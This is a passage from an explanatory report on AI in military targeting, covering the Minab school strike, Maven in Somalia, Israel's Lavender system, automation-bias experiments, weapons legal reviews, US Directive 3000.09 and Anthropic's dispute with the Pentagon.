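They gave a political explanation. In 2025 a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official instead told CNN that a separate investigation by an officer from outside Central Command had replaced the third stage. The officer submitted findings in April, and Central Command then kept them for further examination because, the official said, the failures went back years.

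The organisation that carried out each attack controlled the evidence about it. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. After the Minab attack, Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with service members, so even other commanders who were still bombing Iran could not learn from them.

### Violation, war crime or mistake

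In a legal analysis published in March, Orenstein treats these as separate questions. The school was a civilian object, so attacking it on its face violated the rule of distinction. The United States holds that attackers satisfy the rule if they reasonably believe, in good faith, that the target is lawful, so the quality of the checks is decisive.

The case that the attack broke the rule on precautions is stronger. The target was a fixed building, the change was visible in unclassified imagery, and the planners were not under fire. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with the rule. An article on Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify targets also covers the reliability of the AI system that proposes them. Another question is whether anyone checked the effect of the first missile before the next ones hit.

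Orenstein applies the treaty of the International Criminal Court, under which an attack on civilian objects is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directs it at them. Someone who mistakes a school for a naval building does not intend to attack a school. Orenstein thinks a prosecution for dereliction of duty under American military law is more likely, since that charge can rest on negligence. Prosecutors would have to identify who had the duty to update or check the record.

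A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). That is a different offence from deliberately targeting a school. The mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply, so it reached its finding without the US government's evidence.

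Between the two analyses, CNN reported that commanders had bypassed the warnings about old data. Orenstein had doubted that commanders could be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong classification. The warnings CNN described were more general. A commander who knows that a file is old doesn't necessarily know that the building in it is now a school, so these warnings support a case for negligence more than one for intent.

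### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI generally makes attacks more or less harmful. The best-known attempt to find out compares American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image recognition arrived at an airbase there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from Shabibi's investigation.

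| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven could have caused the increase in strikes, since its purposes include finding more targets faster.

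The share of strikes that harmed civilians is a better measure of accuracy. The reported shares correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes before and 31 of 153 after, or 14% and 20%. A standard test divides the difference between two shares by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of strikes, and *p* is the share for both periods combined, 40 of 217. The result is about 1.07, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 28% of the time. The figures are compatible with any change from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of 17.

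The Somali figures are equally weak evidence that Maven failed to help. Shabibi is right that there is no evidence of reduced harm, but if Maven had halved the share to 7%, a comparison this small would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop. Palantir, Maven's maker, told the journalists that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the figures can't confirm that either.

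A larger sample would not remove the other problems. According to The Intercept (2020), Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the harm without AI.

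Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. Suppose it contributed to a third of the later strikes. If the other two thirds still harmed civilians 14% of the time, the Maven strikes must have done so 32% of the time to bring the overall share to 20%. But if the Maven strikes harmed civilians only 5% of the time, the others must have done so about 27% of the time. The published totals fit both cases. Special forces also disconnected the early software for a while, so some of the strikes "after Maven" probably took place without it.

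The counts are uncertain because several armed forces operate in Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that researchers using broad criteria can attribute another country's strike to the United States, while those using narrow criteria can miss covert American strikes. The two periods together contain at least 104 deaths, but Airwars's minimum for the entire campaign since 2007 is only 91 when it leaves out weaker reports. The comparison therefore probably includes some of those weaker reports.

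### Data for a real comparison

The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so an analyst could split the earlier period in Airwars' existing records at March 2017. If civilian harm rose that spring, the rules would be a better explanation than the software. The answer would be rough, though, because there are only 64 strikes to divide.

To compare AI-assisted strikes with others properly, the military would have to record whether AI proposed, ranked or checked each target, along with the type of target and the rules in force. It would also have to count the targets that people examined and rejected, since the main benefit of an AI system may be helping officers call off bad attacks. Investigators would then visit the sites of a random sample of strikes, or get as close as they could, without knowing which strikes had used AI. Otherwise they might search harder for mistakes in the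 AI-assisted ones.

The military could deal with changing rules by introducing the software in stages. If it had enough for only half its targeting teams, it could choose those teams by lot each month and compare them with the rest, who would be fighting the same war under the same orders. By the formula used earlier for comparing error rates, it would need roughly 580 strikes in each group to detect a difference as large as the one in Somalia (14% versus 20%). Lawyers would still have to decide which of the attacks that harmed civilians were unlawful.

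## Human approval and legal responsibility for violations

Suppose an autonomous drone kills soldiers who have dropped their rifles and raised their hands. Investigators recover a complete log, and lawyers agree that the attack was unlawful. If a soldier had fired, prosecutors would know whom to charge, but here they have to consider the people who built, bought and launched the drone, each of whom may have a good defence.

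### The argument for a gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem for all learning machines. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can foresee and control what it does. Matthias argued that neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns from experience, so society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

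In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and has not malfunctioned. The programmers may have warned the army that the system would make choices they could not control. The commander took a risk, but did not order the killing and could not have stopped it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

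No weapon in use today has reasons in Sparrow's sense. A drone that attacks surrendering soldiers has most likely failed to recognise their raised hands, so Matthias's point about unpredictability is more relevant to current systems.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tested how people react to a version of Sparrow's story. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory and a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the people involved when the AI did the bombing. If military judges react the same way, officers could escape some blame by delegating to machines.

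*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, accepts that a commander who deliberately uses a robot to kill civilians is guilty of a crime. But it finds that neither criminal nor civil law offers a reliable remedy when a robot carries out an unlawful attack that nobody intended.

### Intent and a known error rate

War crimes require a guilty state of mind. Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted the knowledge test as requiring virtual certainty. In 2003, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the troops besieging Sarajevo. The trial judges held that recklessness, a lower standard, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians,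 but negligence was not.

Suppose tests show that one in ten of the people a drone selects is a civilian. A commander who launches it once takes a 10% risk of attacking a civilian. That is far from virtual certainty, but a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient intent might convict if the commander had no good reason to take the risk. A commander who launches the drone 50 times has a 99.5% chance of attacking at least one civilian (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), but doesn't know on which launch.

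Whether that commander intends to attack civilians is an open question in international criminal law. Prosecutors usually have to prove particular attacks, and the commander could truthfully say of each one that the target was probably a fighter. But someone who keeps launching the drone knows roughly how many civilians it will hit in total. This weakens Matthias's argument, because engineers may be unable to predict a single decision and still know the error rate quite well. Similarly, an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down in a year but not which ones.

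### Commanders and subordinates

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must show that troops under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and that the commander knew or should have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly because a drone can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. When software only recommends targets, a human subordinate approves them, but if that officer made an honest mistake, there is again no crime. Suppose a colonel knows that her officers approve targets without reading the files. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could convict an officer and then the colonel, while one that requires virtual certainty would probably acquit both.

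AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability* lists states, commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers as parties that could be held accountable. Even with this many candidates, a violation may lead to no conviction, because each person contributed only a part and may have known little about the others' parts. Boulanin and colleagues note that states have not settled whether responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with one person or several, or how several people's contributions combine.

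### Claims against states and manufacturers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and claimants generally don't have to prove that any individual had criminal intent. Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates its rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". The state is still responsible when a weapon relies on software, because its own forces launched the weapon. But the rules on attacks depend partly on what the attackers reasonably believed, so a state can argue that an unforeseeable error was not a violation.

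Claimants also need to know which state to sue. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish state responsibility without satisfactorily attributing an autonomous weapon's conduct to a state. Attribution could easily fail for a cheap drone that several armies use.

Legal claims can take years to resolve even when everyone knows who fired, as happened after the *Vincennes* attack on Iran Air Flight 655. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families depended on their government to bring the case, because only states can sue in that court. In other countries' courts, state immunity usually blocks claims over the conduct of armed forces in war.

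Some of the families also sued the American government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims. American law bars suits against the government over the military's wartime combat activities, and the judges extended this protection to the manufacturers.

Another American defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a suit by the father of a Marine who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch of a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it alone knew about.

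Machine learning may weaken this second defence. Engineers can specify how a hatch should open, but not which pictures show a civilian, so a claimant could argue that the government never approved a specification for the decision that killed someone. But the protection in *Koohi* doesn't depend on specifications, so a suit over a wartime attack would probably still fail.

### Responsibility without a crime

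Many military lawyers think the responsibility gap is exaggerated. Michael Schmitt, for example, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that someone remains responsible even when no person controls a particular engagement, because a person decided to use the weapon. On this view, commanders are responsible for accepting a system's limits if they knew about them, and for failing to ask if they didn't.

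This argument is morally persuasive, but its legal force depends on the offence. Failing to ask about a weapon's limits is negligence, which may support a charge of dereliction of duty but usually not a war crimes charge. The gap in responsibility is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggested, but it still covers some of the most serious charges.

Soldiers' mistakes also leave a gap in legal responsibility. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021 killed ten civilians, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone. A soldier who reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter commits no crime, and even when investigators suspect a crime, few cases end in a conviction. Soldiers and machines differ most clearly in acts such as killing prisoners. A soldier who shoots men with raised hands has usually committed murder, but the law may treat the same killing by a drone as an accident.

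In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed requiring states to compensate victims of serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody had committed a war crime. She compared the problem with the factory and railway accidents of the industrial revolution, which led courts to develop modern rules on civil liability. A later article, *War Torts* (2022), extended the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians, with or without autonomous weapons.

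The later version would require claimants to prove only who attacked and what harm the attack caused, not what the software calculated or the officer believed. It would also give a defence ministry a financial reason to find errors before they harm civilians. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and few states are likely to agree to pay for attacks that are currently lawful. Families who want a particular person held responsible for a death may not regard money as accountability.

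### Whether better records would help

A log may record that an engineer lowered a threshold on Monday and a major approved the target on Thursday. If both acted reasonably, the log does not make either of them legally responsible for a resulting violation.

Records of an error are more useful to prosecutors if the error happens again. Suppose software mistakes an ambulance for an ammunition truck and the system destroys it, and nobody could have foreseen the error. Investigators send their findings to every commander who uses the system. If a commander then lets it select similar vehicles without an extra check and it destroys a second ambulance, prosecutors have evidence of recklessness that they lacked in the first case, because the commander had been told of the error.

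This works only if someone has a duty to read the findings. Otherwise commanders have a reason not to read them, since a report that would help them prevent the next mistake would also help a prosecutor. The "should have known" standard of command responsibility partly counters that reason, but it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Armies usually answer concerns about responsibility by saying that a person approves every attack. The best-known test of that answer comes from the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The AI Incident Database reproduces it as *‘Lavender’* (2024).

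According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 lists features that such a system could use, including changing phones often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. A related system, the Gospel, marked buildings.

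About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. The army then authorised sweeping use of the lists. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only identity check required was to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer called B. described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

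If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. That number is uncertain because the rate came from a sample. If the sample had 300 people, for example, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The rate may also have been higher at times. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores, and the sample could not show how accurate the system was at those scores. The staff also reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so someone could be affiliated without being a lawful target.

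Checking that a target was male couldn't catch the errors that the officers described. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had the same name as a militant. If a militant gave his phone to his brother and Lavender marked the brother, the brother would still pass the check.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. In a reply to the Guardian, they said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. They also said that they use no AI system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist, and that analysts must independently verify each target. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

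The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 and Local Call, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, three people familiar with Israel's systems also described Lavender's scores.

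The dispute about human checks is harder to settle. The Post reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, which contradicts the claim that 20-second checks were general practice. But it also reported that at the start of the war the army reduced the pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

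The two sides may be describing different things, since the IDF quotes its directives while the officers describe what people did under pressure. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly compatible and says the crucial question is whether analysts did a second round of vetting after the machine's initial screening. Fortune (2024) cautioned that none of the officers was named and that it couldn't verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that nobody can fully assess the officers' claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

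Lack of time explains only part of the alleged practice. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. The Post reported that the army's target centre had about 300 soldiers. If each had worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on every person in a little over two weeks. They had other work, including vetting buildings, but the army could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each person if it had wanted to. One source told +972 that it wasn't worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant.

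B. defended the system with an argument much like Arkin's, expressing more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. may be right about the effect of anger, but that doesn't explain why soldiers' checks of the system's output had to be so cursory, since a system with a 10% error rate still needs someone to find its errors.

If the officers' account is accurate, the accountability gap is smaller than Matthias's argument implies. People set the threshold, accepted the sample's 10% error rate, and decided what the check would cover. Their decisions shaped thousands of attacks, while B. mostly carried those decisions out. Investigators who looked only at the name on each approval would miss the people who most influenced the result.

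### Approving a number nobody can check

The Post's investigation also describes approvals by senior commanders. The reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an algorithm. An analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that the person preparing the report always knew whether a finding came from an algorithm. A commander who doesn't know that a recommendation came from software can't allow for the software's error rate. The army therefore loses a check on the software, and the commander may have a good defence in court.

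In another case, a unit had to estimate how many civilians remained in the area of about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided that count by the number of residents. If the result was 25% or less, a green light appeared and the analysts could pass the building to a commander.

Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and 240 phones are connected. The software estimates that 24% of residents remain and shows green. But if half of those remaining are children without phones, the true figure is 480 people, or 48%. The soldier who described the method to the Post objected that it ignored children and switched-off phones. A commander who approves the strike after seeing a green light has made a decision about proportionality, but the most important fact in that decision, the number of people present, may be half the true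 number.

Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The IDF told the Post that such tools have, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. The IDF has not published figures that would let outsiders test this claim.

### Experiments with advice from a machine

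Accounts from Gaza suggest that officers sometimes accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Experiments have found both this bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft as belonging to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden and shown for seven or ten seconds. After most answers, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and the participant could switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether they described the adviser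 as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it should have contradicted them about half of the time. If they switched only when it did, they followed the contradicting advice nearly half of the time. The chance of switching to follow an AI's advice was about 20% for people who knew very little about AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Participants were most likely to switch when the adviser was a well-tested human, so they did not defer to AI in particular.

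Most participants were also bad at the task. They identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice. The main measure counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so it shows how often people relied on advice, not how often the advice misled them.

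Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education. The researchers focused on the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets also responded more to how the adviser was described, switching their answers almost twice as often when it was described as extensively tested.

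The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public. This figure is probably much too high. It covers 516 trials, close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets should have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

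The cadets' better result on wrong advice is encouraging, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets were much better at identifying the aircraft during practice, although the difference on wrong advice remained after controlling for practice scores. They also took the test three years after the public did. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

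The largest experimental study of serving soldiers used a more realistic setting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that the difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

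The result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. It does not show that they would catch a machine's mistakes, because a person can distrust AI and approve fewer of its targets without knowing which ones are wrong. The participants were also not under the kind of pressure B. described in Gaza, with a commander shouting for more targets.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which participants identified targets and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. The advice reduced their accuracy by about 20% in both simulations. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally, which suggests that people resist a machine's advice to kill more than its advice to spare.

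People may rely on a machine when they have little ability to judge for themselves, and resist it when they have information and the stakes are obvious, which would reconcile these findings. If so, the worrying case is an officer whose only evidence about a target comes through the system that proposed it. The experiments may also understate the problem. The AI's advice in the aircraft tests was wrong half the time, and a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently very accurate.

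### What a logged approval proves

An approval in a log proves that someone using a particular officer's account pressed a button at a particular time, but not that the officer looked at the evidence, understood it, or felt free to say no. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

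Human approval can even make accountability worse if the officer signs without exercising judgement. The officer then takes the blame for a system that others designed and whose pace others set. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The simplest additional measure is how long the officer spends on the review. If the video of a target lasts ten minutes and the officer approves the target after 20 seconds, the officer didn't watch all of it. The system can also record which files the officer opened. These records can reveal a careless review, but they can't prove that the officer was careful, since an officer can open every file without reading it.

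Rejection rates say more, provided the army has an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If the share of wrong recommendations is *e* and officers reject a share *r* that is smaller than *e*, then:

share of approved targets that are wrong ≥ (*e* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

If 10% of recommendations are wrong and 1% are rejected, at least 9.1% of the approved targets are wrong, even if every rejection was correct. But a high rejection rate is not necessarily good. The table shows four hypothetical officers who each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. It assumes that ten of the wrong targets, and none of the right ones, are women.

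| Officer | Wrong targets rejected (of 100) | Right targets rejected (of 900) | Rejection rate | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Checks only that the target is a man | 10 | 0 | 1% | 9.1% |
| Rejects three in ten at random | 30 | 270 | 30% | 10% |
| Studies the evidence | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The officer who rejects the most targets does no better than the one who rejects none. An army has to know which recommendations were wrong to distinguish these two from an officer who studies the evidence. It can plant false targets for this purpose. Airport security services similarly insert images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage and record whether screeners notice.

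Testers could plant incorrect targets in a targeting system's queue, such as a clinic labelled as a command post or a civilian with the same name as a militant. The system would have to block any attack on a planted target, however many people approved it. If an officer catches all 30 planted targets, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the officer misses fewer than 10% of similar targets. If planted targets make up 2% of the queue and the officer reviews 50 recommendations a day, reviewing 30 of them takes about a month. Testers should also check how many correct targets the officer rejects, because an officer who rejects everything would also catch every planted target.

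Planted targets may also make officers more attentive. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A targeting system whose error rate falls from 10% to 1% could therefore make its reviewers worse at finding the remaining errors.

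Adding a second approver may help less than expected. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes flight simulations in which crews who decided together were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. Participants did better if researchers had warned them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system, and so did people who were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions. A second officer would probably be more useful if they judged a sample of targets without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first officer's answer.

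Officers may learn to recognise planted targets, particularly if testers reuse them, or may take real ones less seriously because any target could be a test. A commander might also object to spending officers' time on false targets during a battle. Testers could run most tests during quieter periods, but they would need to run some on the busiest days, when a tired officer with a long queue is most likely to approve everything.

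An army that collects these figures also creates evidence about its commanders. Suppose a general reads in a monthly report that a unit's officers catch only 20% of planted false targets, and orders them to work faster. If the unit then bombs a clinic, the general can't rely on the approving officer's signature as proof that the target was properly checked. Prosecutors would still have to meet the legal standard for a crime, but they would have a dated document showing what the general knew.

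## Legal reviews, national rules and treaty talks

Nearly everyone who checks an AI weapon before its first attack works for the government that wants to use it. Lawyers in the defence ministry read the specifications, military testers run the trials, and senior officials sign the approval. They can see secret test results that outsiders can't, but they seldom publish what they find. Some of them also answer to people who badly want the weapon.

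### What a weapons lawyer does

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty starts while the state is still studying or developing the weapon, and it also covers weapons bought abroad. Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over a battlefield, recognises armoured vehicles and dives on them. Practice varies, but a legal review would run roughly like this:

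1. The lawyers decide whether the drone counts as a weapon, or as a means or method of warfare.
2. They look for a rule that bans this kind of weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
3. They ask whether it would cause suffering that serves no military purpose. An ordinary explosive warhead usually passes.
4. They ask whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects as the law requires.
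5. They approve it, reject it or set conditions, such as no use within two kilometres of a town.

A specification sheet is usually enough for the first three steps. For the fourth, the lawyers need to know how often the drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, and in what terrain. Their conclusion can therefore be no more reliable than the engineers' tests. They also judge the weapon in its normal or expected use, so an approved weapon can still carry out unlawful attacks.

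With software, even the first step, deciding whether a legal review is needed, can be difficult. A ministry might decide that a decision support system needs no review because it doesn't fire anything. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the opposite problem, that a definition UN experts adopted in September 2026 could bring too much under review. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. In a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so a literal reading could subject a radar to legal review merely because its data might one day reach an autonomous weapon.

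More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers know of perhaps twenty that review new weapons systematically. Others may do so quietly, since Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews or even disclose that they conduct them. The United States, which never joined the protocol, has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

### When the weapon changes after its review

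A missile that passes legal review in 2026 will probably have the same warhead and guidance in 2030. Fitting a new warhead takes months, and everyone involved knows about it. But engineers can replace a drone's recognition software overnight, and a six-month review can't keep up with changes that fast.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that UN experts were discussing in December 2025, asks states to review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or on its expected effects. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because it allows permissive readings. The threshold is also hard to apply. Suppose engineers retrain a drone to find tanks in snow, and the manufacturer reports a minor improvement. The new version finds more tanks, but it now mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry once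 in 100 cases instead of once in 1,000. The lawyers can't tell that the change is significant until somebody has retested the software on ambulances.

One solution is to approve a procedure for updating the weapon along with the weapon itself. The lawyers would specify which changes the engineers may make, which tests every new version must pass, and which results would ground the drone until a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical software that uses AI. Unlike medical software, though, the drone would face enemies trying to fool it, so the military tests would have to change as the enemy's tactics did.

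### Who signs under Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version was still in force in March 2026. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy this requirement by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then chooses targets by itself, so a person doesn't have to approve each target.

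Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need a second approval before the military fields them, from the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver. Until the end of 2029, the Pentagon must also give congressional defence committees an annual report on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

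The directive requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request operator input. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. But the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify how many trials are enough, so two programmes could meet it with very different evidence.

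It also doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. The senior review doesn't cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, or supervised systems such as Phalanx when they defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. The biggest omission is decision support, so the Pentagon could use the Maven Smart System for thousands of strikes in Iran without the approvals that a single new autonomous drone might need.

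### Half as many independent testers

The officials who sign these approvals need test results from people who don't depend on the weapon's success. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 for this reason. The armed services conduct most of the trials themselves, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, assesses the results and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Its staff can read classified results and report that a weapon doesn't work.

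In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may have duplicated what the services do, but AI needs more testing than older weapons because every retrained version is partly a new system. The services can still run the tests, so the cuts mainly reduce the number of people who can check a service's favourable results without having a stake in them.

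### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Developers know things about their software that the military's testers may not. In early 2026, Anthropic publicly judged its own language model, Claude, unfit for a military use. Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Hegseth wanted contracts with AI companies to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons.

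Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February that the best current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger civilians and American troops. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove essential to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

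Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, when laws and Pentagon policy already set limits. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a war. The company said it had no access to the model once the military was running it on classified systems.

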